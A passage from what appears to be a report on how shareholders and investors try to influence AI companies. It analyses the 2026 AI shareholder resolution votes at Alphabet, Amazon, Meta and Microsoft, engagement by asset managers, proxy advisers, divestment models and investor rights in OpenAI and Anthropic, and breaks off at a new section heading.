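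A linked change would make it harder for shareholders to put forward a resolution without the rule. They could still pay to send out their own proxy materials, but the company could use proxies from other shareholders to vote against a resolution it had left off its proxy card, unless those shareholders had ticked a box to withhold that power.

### What could replace the rule

Delaware, where about 65% of S&P 500 companies were incorporated in 2024, may write its own rule on shareholder resolutions. National Law Review's *Delaware Considers a Path for Shareholder Proposals* (2026) describes a draft law that a council of the state's bar association published on 9 November. A shareholder would need to have held $250,000 of shares for a year, ten times the current one-year minimum. Up to ten shareholders could file together if they held $1 million between them. Only companies worth at least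 $30 billion would have to print resolutions, and the largest would have to print no more than three a year. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have each averaged about 12 a year over the past five years. The law would take effect only if the SEC abolished its own rule, and it would not be ready for 2027.

Texas already has higher thresholds, adopted in 2025. A filer needs $1 million of voting shares or 3% of the total, held for six months, and must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. These terms apply only to companies that have opted into them in their governing documents. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so its shareholders should check whether it has opted in.

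Companies can also promise to keep the current terms. In September 2026 Microsoft agreed in writing with Paul Chesser, a director at the National Legal and Policy Center, to keep the existing ownership thresholds for one year, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Chesser hopes other companies will do the same. His group had put similar resolutions to Oracle and to Procter & Gamble, which asked its shareholders to vote against the resolution, partly because the SEC had not yet published its proposal.

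Microsoft probably gave up little by agreeing. Reuters mentions no earlier refusal, so it is unclear whether Chesser changed the company's mind or asked for something it was willing to give. Under the agreement, someone with $2,000 of Microsoft shares should still meet the ownership test for the 2027 meeting even if the SEC abolishes the rule before then. But Microsoft's public statement covers only eligibility. If the company left out a resolution on other grounds, the filer would probably still have to go to court.

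## Reading the votes on AI resolutions and what followed

Support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Most of the AI resolutions that have reached a vote anywhere were at these three companies. The decline does not necessarily mean that investors have lost interest. The average can fall without any investor changing their mind, because the resolutions change every year and founders hold most of the votes at two of the three companies.

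In 2024, filers took AI resolutions to media companies as well as technology companies. They probably chose Netflix, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery because AI had been a central issue in the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes the year before. By 2025, nearly all AI resolutions went to technology companies or closely related businesses.

### The 2026 results

The best result of 2026 came at Amazon, where 18.4% of votes supported a request for a report on how the company would meet its climate commitments as AI and data centres use more energy. Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, reported that the nonprofit As You Sow, the fund manager Trillium and two religious investors had filed the same request at Alphabet and Meta.

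The table gives the main results. The Alphabet results come from the company's official vote count in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), and the others come from Glass Lewis. SHARE is the Shareholder Association for Research and Education, a Canadian nonprofit that acted for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada.

| Company | What the filers wanted | Filers | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
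| Amazon | Report on climate commitments and data centres | As You Sow, Trillium, religious investors | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | The same | The same | 7.3% |
| Meta | The same | The same | 6.9% |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of improper use of outside data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% |
| Meta | The same | The same | 10.2% |
| Alphabet | Outside assessment of how to reduce AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% |
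| Alphabet | AI oversight written into the audit committee's charter | SHARE | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI development | Inspire Investing | 1.5% |

The boards usually replied that they were already doing what the filers wanted. At Alphabet, for example, Vancity cited lawsuits over falsehoods that Google's AI had produced and a test in which Google's Gemini model repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board answered that the company already blocks harmful output and watermarks AI-generated images, and that one in-house team had run more than 350 exercises in 2025 to find ways of making the models misbehave. It concluded that an outside assessment would add nothing.

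Smaller AI users faced similar requests and responded similarly. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* that SHARE asked the e-commerce company Shopify to commit to respecting human rights when it uses AI. Shopify's board called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem", and shareholders rejected it.

### Taking out the founders' votes

Alphabet's results look different without the founders' shares. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes on each resolution in June 2026, counting abstentions. Alphabet's Class B shares, the ten-vote class held almost entirely by insiders, had 8,358 million votes. If the holders of those shares used every vote and followed the board's advice, everyone else cast

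12,370 − 8,358 = 4,012 million votes,

or 32.4% of the total. That is the most a resolution could win if all the Class B votes went against it. Even if every other voter had supported SHARE's request, it would have lost by about two to one.

The same subtraction gives an estimate of support among outside shareholders. The National Legal and Policy Center's request about data won 1,511 million votes, which is 12.2% of all votes cast but about 38% of the remaining 4,012 million. Dividing any other result at that meeting by 0.324 gives the equivalent estimate, so Vancity's 9.3% becomes 29% and SHARE's 3.7% becomes about 12%.

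Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so any estimate of outside support depends on how Class B holders are assumed to have voted. Directors and executives own 92.2% of the Class B shares and presumably voted with the board. The remaining 7.8% carry about 650 million votes. If their holders did not vote, outside support for the data request was about 32%, and if they all voted for it, about 21%. The 38% is therefore the highest figure consistent with the count. The true figure is probably not far below it, since there is no particular reason to think these holders broke with the board.

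A resolution to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1%. If all Class B votes went against it, the most it could have won was 32.4%, and 96% of the other votes supported it. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, the only other result that would have changed without the Class B votes was the one on executives' pay, so none of the AI resolutions would have passed.

Low turnout also makes a resolution harder to refile. Class B shares had 58.9% of the available votes but 67.6% of those cast, because many ordinary shareholders did not vote. At that turnout, a resolution needs about 15% of outside votes to reach the first refiling level of 5%, 46% to reach the second and 77% to reach the third. The lower figures given earlier for Alphabet assumed that only the two founders opposed the resolution and that everyone else voted.

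### Companies with one vote per share

Campaigners often blame founders' shares for their defeats. McLauchlan reported that SHARE expected to lose at Shopify for this reason. The climate resolution is a fair test of this explanation, because shareholders at three companies voted on the same request in the same season. It won 18.4% at Amazon, which has no special class of shares. It won up to 23% of outside votes at Alphabet and about 18% at Meta, assuming that Meta's founder opposed it and every other shareholder voted.

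Founders' votes therefore explain why the official result was so much lower at Alphabet and Meta than at Amazon. The resolution would have lost even without them, because roughly four out of five outside votes at each company were against it or were abstentions.

Microsoft also has one vote per share, and its shareholders have given some of the strongest support for resolutions involving AI. At its 2025 meeting, over 26% of votes backed a resolution on human rights due diligence, the checks a company makes on whether its business contributes to abuses. Another resolution, on the human rights risks of putting data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia, won over 27%. Both figures come from the filers' side, in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

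Human rights may draw more investor support than AI governance in general. The same document quotes a nun whose congregation had filed a resolution at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments. She said 56% of investors other than insiders supported a human rights impact assessment there. Investors who care little about committee charters may still worry about a company's products being used in a war.

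The due diligence resolution is on Microsoft's ballot again, and shareholders will vote on 8 December 2026. The filers want a report on whether the company's checks work, and in particular whether customers such as armed forces misuse its AI and cloud services. Led by a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, the filers together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million in 2025. According to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), the board opposes this resolution and three others, which cover climate disclosure, data operations in conflict regions, and separating the roles of chair and chief executive.

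The result was still pending at the start of December. It will need no adjustment for founders' votes, so it can be compared directly with the 26% of 2025. A clear rise would suggest that support for AI resolutions depends heavily on what they are about.

Support percentages are comparable only if they are calculated on the same basis. Glass Lewis put support for Amazon's data centre resolution at 20.1% in 2025, while ICCR's *Amazon 2025 Shareholder Proposals* (2025), a list from a coalition of religious investors, gives 23.2%. The coalition may have left out insiders' shares, as campaigners often do. Either method is legitimate, but the difference between the two figures is not evidence that support rose.

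### Why the average fell

Three AI resolutions came to a vote in both 2025 and 2026, so their results can be compared directly. Support for the request about outside data went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, and support for the climate request at Amazon went from 20.1% to 18.4%. Average support for the three fell by half a point, from 14.1% to 13.6%. The average for all AI resolutions at these companies fell by 2.2 points, so most of that fall came from changes in which resolutions were on the ballot.

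The 2026 average includes one result that may hardly count as a vote. Glass Lewis reports 0.001% support for a resolution asking Amazon to set up an AI advisory council representing workers. Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026) lists four shareholder resolutions on the ballot, none of them about a council, while Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) counts five presented at the meeting. The council request was probably the fifth, raised from the floor after nearly all shareholders had voted by proxy. Glass Lewis says only that the number of AI resolutions reached double digits. If there were ten, leaving this one out would raise the average from 7.6% to 8.4%.

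More prescriptive requests also did badly. Glass Lewis suggests that SHARE's proposal suffered partly because investors think audit committees already have too much to do. But prescriptiveness cannot be the whole explanation, since Inspire Investing asked only for a report on water and won 1.5% of the vote.

Conservative groups now file many resolutions at large companies, and most of these win very little support. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) counted 39 resolutions at very large companies that had won less than 3% by 21 May. Conservative filers submitted 23 of them and progressive filers four. An AI resolution at IBM had failed by then, with 2.4% of votes supporting a report on how the company removes bias from its models and whether doing so makes them less accurate.

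A filer's politics do not determine the result, though. The National Legal and Policy Center is also conservative, and its request won the most support of the AI resolutions at Alphabet and Meta. The request concerned the use of data that a company may have no right to, a legal and financial risk that investors of any political view can take seriously.

The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also pulled back from environmental and social resolutions, Raimonde reported. This shift began before AI became a common subject of resolutions. Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023), a review by a group that campaigns on technology companies, noted that support for nearly every repeated resolution at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell that year. It suggested that political attacks on socially minded investing had made investors wary, and that the companies might have been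 lobbying other shareholders.

Fund managers may also think that the companies have already provided enough information. NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, voted against the Amazon climate resolution in 2026, explaining that it does not support resolutions where a company has no significant gaps in how it manages or reports the issue. Falling support could partly reflect past success if earlier resolutions led companies to fill such gaps, but a campaigner would need a record of earlier refusals to show this.

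These explanations fit 2026 better than the much larger fall between 2024 and 2025. One weak resolution, which asked Alphabet for a report on discrimination by generative AI, contributed to that earlier fall. It won about 0.5% of the vote, with 57 million votes for and 12,419 million against, according to the count reproduced by Equibles. But one such result could hardly have halved the average, and it is unclear how much of the rest of the fall came from weaker resolutions and how much from investors withdrawing support.

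### Changes credited to resolutions

The clearest claim that an AI resolution changed a frontier developer's conduct concerns Alphabet. In October 2025 the company created a board Risk and Compliance Committee, and in 2026 it cited the committee as a reason to vote against SHARE's proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the committee's creation as the one case in which a resolution influenced the company, and as an effect that came before the vote.

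The dates contradict this. In its resolution, SHARE objects to changes Alphabet made to its committee charters in October 2025, so it must have written the resolution after the committee existed. In its case to Alphabet's shareholders before the meeting, SHARE (2026) also gave a different cause, a lawsuit shareholders brought after competition authorities took action against Google. They sued the directors on the company's behalf, claiming the board had allowed anticompetitive behaviour. In the June 2025 settlement, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to divide risk oversight between two committees.

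Shareholders did have an effect here, but through a lawsuit over competition law. SHARE considered the new arrangement a step backwards on human rights. When Alphabet rewrote the committee charters, it removed wording from 2020 that made a committee responsible for overseeing civil and human rights. The board defended broad wording, saying it lets committees be "nimble and flexible".

SHARE's resolution had one small result. In opposing it, Alphabet explained how its directors divide responsibility for AI. The full board oversees AI strategy, the new committee handles legal, policy and reputational risks, the audit committee covers infrastructure, and the compensation committee deals with AI staff. SHARE acknowledged that Alphabet had not made this clear since the reorganisation. There is little doubt that the resolution prompted the explanation, since Alphabet gave it in a direct reply.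 But the explanation does not commit the board to anything or show which directors see safety test results before a model is released.

In 2025, while resolutions about AI were going to a vote at its parent company, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms. SHARE complained that shareholders could not tell whether the board had known about the change.

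Microsoft may be a better example of a company responding to a shareholder vote. Its first review of the Israeli military's use of its products found no misuse. After journalists reported otherwise, a second review found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft published a summary of the second review in June 2026, six months after the 26% vote. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complained that the summary left out the review's methods and did not say whether the military had used the data to choose targets.

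The vote may have contributed to the summary, since it came first and the filers wanted to know more about this kind of misuse, but its effect is unproven. By the filers' own account, press reporting prompted the second review, and Microsoft's employees had been raising the same risks since 2024. Microsoft had also promised to share the findings, though it published less than the filers wanted.

Amazon has more clearly refused the climate resolution. In 2026 it again opposed the report that a fifth of the votes had supported the year before. Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that the percentage matters less than giving investors a chance to signal concern and teaching others about the risks. That may be true, but such diffuse influence is very hard to distinguish from the effect of rising electricity bills or local opposition to data centres.

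Some filers withdraw their resolutions after talks with the company. MÉDAC, a Quebec investor rights group, asked 14 companies to sign the Canadian government's voluntary code of conduct on AI. McLauchlan reported that shareholders rejected the request at nine of them, and that others, including Power Corporation, persuaded MÉDAC to withdraw it after discussions. A withdrawal shows that the company was willing to talk, but MÉDAC's request was met only if the company signed the code.

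Resolutions and similar campaigns have changed other companies. Raimonde cites FedEx, which reviewed its severance policy for executives, and Netflix, which began requiring its directors to stand for re-election every year. Both changes concern how a company is run, and they cost little compared with changing what it sells or how quickly. Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that pressed companies to keep their climate promises, announced in May 2026 that it was closing and concluded that its approach "only works at the margins".

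### No vote yet on catastrophic risk

None of the AI resolutions that Glass Lewis and Boardroom Alpha describe for 2026, and none of the four on Microsoft's ballot, deals with people losing control of an AI system, its use in a catastrophe such as a biological attack, or limits on training more capable models. Shareholders may have filed such a resolution in an earlier year, or filed one that a company excluded or that they withdrew, but the 2026 votes do not show investors' views on these questions.

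Some of the resolutions come close. SHARE's would have covered any AI risk that affects human rights, which could include very severe harm. Vancity warned of "epistemic collapse", in which people can no longer tell what is true. The Microsoft filers are concerned with deaths in war, but they ask how customers use the technology, not what it might do by itself.

The filers' own interests help explain the gap. Most are religious investors, pension funds, climate campaigners or conservative groups, and they bring their existing concerns to AI. Rule 14a-8's ordinary business exclusion also discourages filers from asking companies to limit training.

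The 2026 votes give a rough idea of how the draft resolution in the previous section would do. Like Vancity's resolution, it asks for a report, but on how the board oversees AI, as SHARE's did. It might therefore win between 4% and 9% at Alphabet, so it could fall just short of the 5% needed to file again. The filer could blame a poor result on the founders' votes, while Alphabet could cite it as proof that investors were satisfied.

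A vote at Amazon or Microsoft would be easier to interpret. Microsoft is probably the better place to start, because it trains its own models, has a stake in OpenAI and has had a resolution on the misuse of AI win over 26% of the vote. Amazon kept every resolution it challenged in 2026 off its ballot. Microsoft published its last proxy statement in October 2026, so the deadline for submitting resolutions to its 2027 meeting should fall in late June.

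## Engagement, director votes and divestment by asset managers

None of the largest fund managers filed the AI resolutions described above. An investor with billions of dollars in a company can usually get a meeting without filing anything, and can vote against the directors if the meeting goes badly. Some frequent filers are also moving towards private talks. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) reports that As You Sow, one of the groups behind the climate resolution at Amazon, blames the fall in filings on a change in SEC guidance and on political polarisation.

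Investors call these talks engagement. The table lists the steps they can take, roughly in the order in which they usually take them.

| Step | Cost to the investor | Risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish expectations | Staff time | Almost none, unless the investor ties its votes to them |
| Write and meet | Staff time, often over several years | A hostile vote later |
| Join other investors | Less control over the message, and some legal risk in the United States | A larger block of hostile votes |
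| Vote against a director | Little money, but perhaps goodwill | Embarrassment, or the loss of the director if no founder controls the vote |
| Sell the shares | Future returns and all further votes | A slightly lower share price |

In the condition p × L > C, a published expectation or a meeting can only raise p, by making the company think a hostile vote or a sale is more likely. Neither causes the company a loss by itself.

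### What investors have asked for

In August 2023, the managers of Norway's sovereign wealth fund published *Responsible artificial intelligence* (Tangen and Smith Ihenacho), which holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. It calls for extra controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks, and for outsiders to verify AI systems and audit them regularly. It also supports comprehensive regulation. Many safety campaigners want similar independent verification from frontier developers, but the paper sets no deadline and does not commit the fund to voting against a board that refuses.

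At the same time, Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, was pressing companies to use AI. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023) quotes him as saying that companies that ignored it would show themselves to be "complete morons". The two messages are compatible, because the fund then owned shares in 9,200 companies, most of which buy AI rather than develop it. But a developer could reasonably take Tangen's message as encouragement to sell more.

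Legal & General, a large British manager, has made clearer threats on other subjects than on AI. In *LGIM dials up engagement on nature, health and AI*, it announced that from 2024 it would penalise US companies in votes on executive pay if executives used company jets for private trips. On AI, it said only that investors must engage with companies and policymakers on baseline expectations for governance, risk management and transparency. But according to City AM's *Legal and General hits out at Apple's plan*, it announced before Apple's annual meeting that it would defy the board and support a resolution asking for a report on the company's use of AI.

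Other investors have published similar documents. Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and ethical AI investor expectations* covers the ethical and environmental effects of AI, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists questions for investors to ask companies. These documents help funds start conversations with companies, but a company can answer every question without changing its practices.

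### What happens in the meetings

EOS, a service run by the American fund manager Federated Hermes, talks to companies and advises on votes for other investors, whose assets totalled $2.4 trillion at the end of 2025. It chooses about 300 companies for its main programme based on the size of clients' holdings, the seriousness of the risks and the chance of making progress, according to its *Activities & Outcomes Report 2025* (2026). In 2025 it spoke to each of them five times on average, and it reached the chief executive or chair at 73 of them. Most of these talks are private, which EOS says is how it achieves the most.

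*Mitigating AI risks to children* (Teverson and Pandit, 2026) describes EOS's meetings with companies about children and AI. In 2025, EOS met the sustainability team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, in June, a lawyer responsible for online safety at Apple in July, and members of Meta's legal team. It asked companies to design AI with children's safety in mind, to keep assessing the risks after release and to publish how they moderate content. Baidu told EOS it was developing a child-friendly version of its chatbot.

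Teverson and Pandit do not claim that EOS caused any of this. They describe what companies were already doing, and in Meta's case say only that the discussion was constructive and that EOS encouraged more transparency. The meetings may have helped, but there is no record of a company refusing a request and later making the change.

EOS does sometimes report successes elsewhere, and it sends the drafts to the companies to check. These checks make factual mistakes less likely, but they are weaker evidence that EOS caused a change, since a company has little reason to object to being described as responsive to its shareholders.

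### The coalition on ethical AI

The largest joint effort is a coalition of 64 investors, who manage $11.3 trillion, and 14 civil society groups. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social impact, brought it together in 2022. At first it aimed only to persuade 44 technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. The Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that 19 did so within a year and a half.

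The alliance describes this as a correlation, but adds that some companies said privately that the investors had prompted or sped up their decision, which outsiders cannot check. Companies outside the 44 were also publishing principles. Among 100 technology companies that the alliance has followed since 2020, the number with principles doubled from 15 to 30 between 2021 and early 2023. The coalition launched its campaign in September 2022, so it had only a few months to contribute to that rise. Companies could also have been responding to the release of ChatGPT that November or to the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act. The coalition probably hastened some of the 19, but how many is unknown.

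Publishing principles also takes little effort. Since 2024 the coalition has asked companies for more, including assessments of how AI affects human rights, evidence of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and a committee with the power to veto or change AI products. Such a committee would also matter for the most advanced models if it could block a product before release. The alliance found that companies still disclosed little about how they put their principles into practice.

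Of the 76 companies that the investor coalition contacted, 52 responded in some way and 31 agreed to meet. Among the biggest American developers, Microsoft gave investors detailed information and access to its chief responsible AI officer, Alphabet and Amazon did little more than acknowledge the approach, and Meta did not respond. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not among the 76. All three were private, so most of the coalition's members had no shares in them to vote.

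This pattern fits the condition in the second section. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could ignore the coalition because it had not threatened them with anything. The alliance now recommends approaching boards directly, naming companies that do not reply and filing resolutions.

### Voting against a director

An investor dissatisfied with a company's answers can vote against the director responsible. Directors normally win easily. The law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) puts their average support at 95.4% across the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies, so a result of 85% is a sign of investor dissatisfaction.

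John Hennessy, who has been on Alphabet's board since 2004 and chairs its governance committee, won 85.0% of the vote in June 2026 (10,516 million of 12,370 million), the lowest of the ten directors standing. Subtracting the Class B votes from both figures, as for the AI resolutions, leaves him 2,158 million of 4,012 million, or 53.8%. This is the lowest support among outside shareholders consistent with the count. If the few Class B holders who are not directors or executives all voted against him, that support was about 70%.

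Hennessy could not have lost, because the Class B votes alone were enough to elect him. Under Alphabet's rules, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and the governance committee reviews the offer. The rule has little effect while the founders support the whole board.

The result also doesn't show what the dissatisfied shareholders wanted, because ballots don't record reasons. Hennessy's opponents were probably concerned about something other than AI. An estimated 96% of outside votes favoured giving every share one vote, an issue that falls to the governance committee on which he sits. Frances Arnold, who is also on that committee, had the second-lowest support. Roger Ferguson would have been an obvious target for a protest about AI, because he chairs the committee that oversees legal, policy and reputational risks from it, but he won 98.5% of the vote and an estimated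 95% of outside votes.

Investors who want a director vote to count as a signal about AI have to announce their reason beforehand. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, did this at Amazon in 2026 when it urged shareholders to oppose three members of the nominating committee and one former member because Amazon had left out resolutions on responsible AI, immigration and union rights. Figures reported by Westcott put support for these directors between 90% and 94%. That is a little below average, but because SOC raised three complaints at once, it is impossible to say how much of the opposition was about AI.

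Shareholders can vote against directors in large numbers when a company's conduct affects them directly. Service Corp International, a funeral company in Texas, made it harder for small shareholders to sue its directors, and 57% of votes went against the chair of its governance committee. The same action led to 45% opposition at South Plains Financial and 39% at Southwest Airlines.

Investors who can credibly threaten to replace directors have had quicker results, though they were pushing companies to use more AI. The hedge fund Starboard Value pressed the travel site TripAdvisor to deploy AI faster to cut costs, and won four of the ten seats on an enlarged board in a settlement. Irenic Capital Management made a similar demand of Snap, which in April announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. The settlement is good evidence that Starboard's pressure worked,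 but Snap might have made its cuts anyway.

### Proxy advisers and the votes

Few funds have enough staff to study every item on thousands of ballots, so many use advice from ISS or Glass Lewis. The table shows average support for shareholder resolutions at Russell 3000 companies in 2026, according to Cooley.

| Type of resolution | ISS recommended voting for | ISS recommended voting against |
|---|---|---|
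| Governance | 41% | 17% |
| Social | 34% | 10% |
| Environmental | 33% | 14% |
| From groups opposed to environmental and social investing | 24% | 3% |

Cooley warns that these are correlations. ISS may recommend resolutions that investors would have supported anyway, because they are better argued or aimed at a company with an obvious problem. The gap is therefore a rough upper limit on ISS's influence.

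For AI, the best way to gauge the influence of the proxy adviser ISS is to compare resolutions on the same ballot. At Alphabet, ISS supported a resolution about outside data, which won 12.2% of the vote, and opposed resolutions on misinformation and board oversight, which won 9.3% and 3.7% respectively. ISS's support may have helped, but the resolutions also differed in content.

A fall in ISS's support for shareholder resolutions may help explain the sharp drop in support for AI resolutions between 2024 and 2025. According to Westcott, ISS supported 43% of environmental and social resolutions in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. Average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta more than halved in 2025 and fell much less afterwards. This does not prove that ISS caused the drop, since its policies respond to its clients' views and to the same political pressures that investors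 face.

ISS seems to have less influence on director votes at recently listed companies. It opposed 36.2% of directors at companies that had gone public since 2016, yet those directors averaged 92.9% support. Cooley suggests this is because insiders often hold many of the shares and big investors give new companies time to change their rules. Big investors will probably show similar patience towards Anthropic and SpaceX.

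Politicians have also targeted proxy advisers. Lewis and colleagues describe Executive Order 14366, which President Trump issued on 11 December 2025, as mainly about these advisers, but say it also asked the SEC to consider curtailing environmental, social and governance resolutions. About nine months later, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Texas, Indiana and Kansas passed laws that would make advisers disclose more, in some cases a written financial analysis, when they recommend voting against a board. Federal courts have blocked enforcement of all three laws against ISS and Glass Lewis.

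The Texas law can still change votes despite the injunction, which protects only the companies that sued. In 2025 As You Sow temporarily changed its voting guidelines to support management on every item at companies based or incorporated in Texas, which include SpaceX. While that policy lasts, a fund that follows As You Sow's guidelines votes with Musk at SpaceX.

### Why the largest index managers hold back

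BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are not members of the coalition on ethical AI. Their business gives them little reason to spend money on engagement. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an index manager's clients own 5% of a company and pay the manager 0.05% of their assets a year. If its staff persuade the company to make a change that adds $1 billion to its value, the clients gain $50 million and the manager earns an extra $25,000 a year. Other shareholders, including customers of rival index funds, gain the remaining $950 million without paying for the engagement. The manager gains no advantage over those rivals, because their funds hold the same shares.

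Index funds also have to hold whatever is in their index, so voting is their managers' only real threat.

An index fund that owns every competing developer gains little if one wins business from another by cutting corners, and a serious AI accident would hurt its other holdings. In principle, it has a stronger reason to want caution than a shareholder who owns only one developer, and it could make the same request of all of them. But investors who press competitors to act alike invite accusations of collusion. Republican state attorneys general investigated climate alliances of banks, insurers and asset managers on these grounds, and many members left before the alliances broke up or largely stopped work. EOS requires each investor in a joint effort to make its own decisions, partly for this reason.

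US disclosure rules also make it risky for large investors to pressure companies. An investor with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report its holding and intentions, but can use a much shorter form if it does not seek to influence control of the company. In February 2025 SEC staff said that an investor could lose the right to the short form by pressuring management, for example by making its vote for directors depend on the company adopting a particular policy. Investors may still explain their views and how these inform their votes.

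This applies to the largest managers at most big companies. In April 2026, BlackRock held about 6% of Alphabet's Class A shares, which gave it 2.5% of the total votes. The guidance discourages managers from telling a board "we will vote against the chair unless you let outsiders test the next model", which is the kind of statement that would make an engagement meeting effective. BlackRock could still vote against the chair without saying so beforehand, but the board would then have to guess why.

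### Selling or staying

An investor who has given up on a company may want to sell its shares. The company loses no cash when investors trade its existing shares, so a sale can hurt it only by lowering the share price enough to make new capital more expensive.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, use a standard model of share prices to estimate this effect. When some investors refuse to hold a company, the others must hold more of it, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. A simplified version of the calculation is

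extra return ≈ A × s² × w × f / (1 − f)

where f is the fraction of all investors' money that refuses to hold the company, w is the company's share of the whole market, s measures how much its price moves independently of other shares, and A is how strongly investors dislike risk. Suppose that 10% of all money shuns a company that makes up 5% of the market, with s at 20% and A at 2. The remaining investors must raise their holding from 5% to about 5.6% of their portfolios, for which they want

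2 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.0004,

or about 0.04 percentage points a year. On a $10 billion data centre paid for with new shares, that is roughly $4 million a year. If half of all money refused, it would be $40 million.

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divestment at realistic levels is too weak to change what companies invest in, and they advise investors to keep their shares and use their votes. Their argument applies strongly to Alphabet, which paid for its 2025 capital spending from its own cash. It applies less well to a company in a private funding round, because they model a large market with many ready buyers, but OpenAI had to cut its price when a fairly small group of investors hesitated.

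*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling shares with voting them in a theoretical model where companies can pay to reduce the harm they do to others. In the model, voting works if most investors care even slightly about that harm. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $1 billion and prevent $5 billion of expected harm to the public. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000 if the measure passed. If she gives harm to strangers a millionth of the weight she gives her own losses, the benefit is worth $5,000 to her, so she votes yes. If she sold her shares, the votes could go to an investor who cares less about the harm.

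In the model, selling shares achieves the best result only if every investor cares a great deal about others. If most investors are purely selfish, they outvote the rest, and selling can do more good than keeping the shares and voting. Founders hold a majority of the votes at most of the listed frontier developers, so they can outvote outside shareholders there even if those shareholders care. Voting has a better chance of working at Microsoft and Amazon, but only if the fund managers who cast most of the votes reflect what savers want.

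The best-known evidence on engagement predates the AI boom. *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, uses one large manager's private records of its engagements with US companies on environmental, social and governance matters from 1999 to 2009. Most of the engagements failed. Companies' shares did better than expected after successful engagements, while failed ones had no clear effect on the price. Engagements on environmental and social issues succeeded more often when investors worked together or when the company was worried about its reputation.

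Those results may be too optimistic for AI. The manager chose which companies to approach and judged for itself when it had succeeded. Companies could also grant many of its requests without harming their business, as the higher share prices suggest. An AI developer could likewise publish its board's oversight arrangements without such harm, but delaying a model that its rivals are about to match would hurt its business.

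## Investing in OpenAI and Anthropic: what rights the money buys

An investor in a private company can negotiate for extra rights before paying, whereas someone who buys shares on a stock exchange gets whatever rights the company has already attached to them. OpenAI's investors can still negotiate this way, and Anthropic's could until the company listed in November 2026.

### What a private investor can ask for

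Private investors normally negotiate rights to protect their money, but someone worried about AI risk could put the same rights to other uses.

| Right | What it gives the investor | A possible use on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A vote on the company's main decisions | Ask to see safety test results before a release |
| Information rights | Regular accounts and reports | Require prompt notice of serious incidents |
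| Veto | Power to block listed actions, such as a sale of the company | Block changes to the company's safety policy |
| Staged payments | Part of the money stays with the investor until the company meets a condition | Pay the rest only after outsiders have tested a model |

A director must act in the company's interests, so an investor who wins a board seat cannot simply give the director orders. Staged payments work better as a threat, because the investor carries it out by doing nothing. A clause might read:

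> The investor will pay the remaining $500 million once an independent evaluator, chosen by both parties, has tested the company's next frontier model for at least four weeks and the investor has received the full report.

This requires a test but not a particular result, so the developer could hand over a worrying report and release the model anyway. The investor could insist that the release wait until the evaluator is satisfied, but this would raise C, the cost of complying, and make the developer more likely to look for the $500 million elsewhere.

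Amazon already pays Anthropic in stages. It has committed up to $33 billion, partly dependent on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis on a site that deals in private companies' shares. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites Amazon's July 2026 quarterly report, in which $15 billion was still outstanding under an arrangement that ends 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November listing counts as one, the arrangement ends in May 2029.

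Competition between investors makes safety terms hard to get. A few lead investors usually negotiate a funding round and the rest accept the same terms, so a small fund that wants safety terms has to persuade a lead investor to ask for them. Lead investors have little reason to risk their place in the round when others are waiting to invest. Fortune (2026) reported that demand for Anthropic's $65 billion round in May was so strong that it raised worries about financial misconduct in the market for private shares.

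OpenAI's latest round is a better opportunity, because OpenAI could not find enough investors at the price it first asked. But OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and investors' special rights usually end when a company lists, since their shares convert into ordinary ones. A safety condition meant to outlast the listing would need to be in a separate contract or in the company's charter.

### How investors and staff brought back Sam Altman

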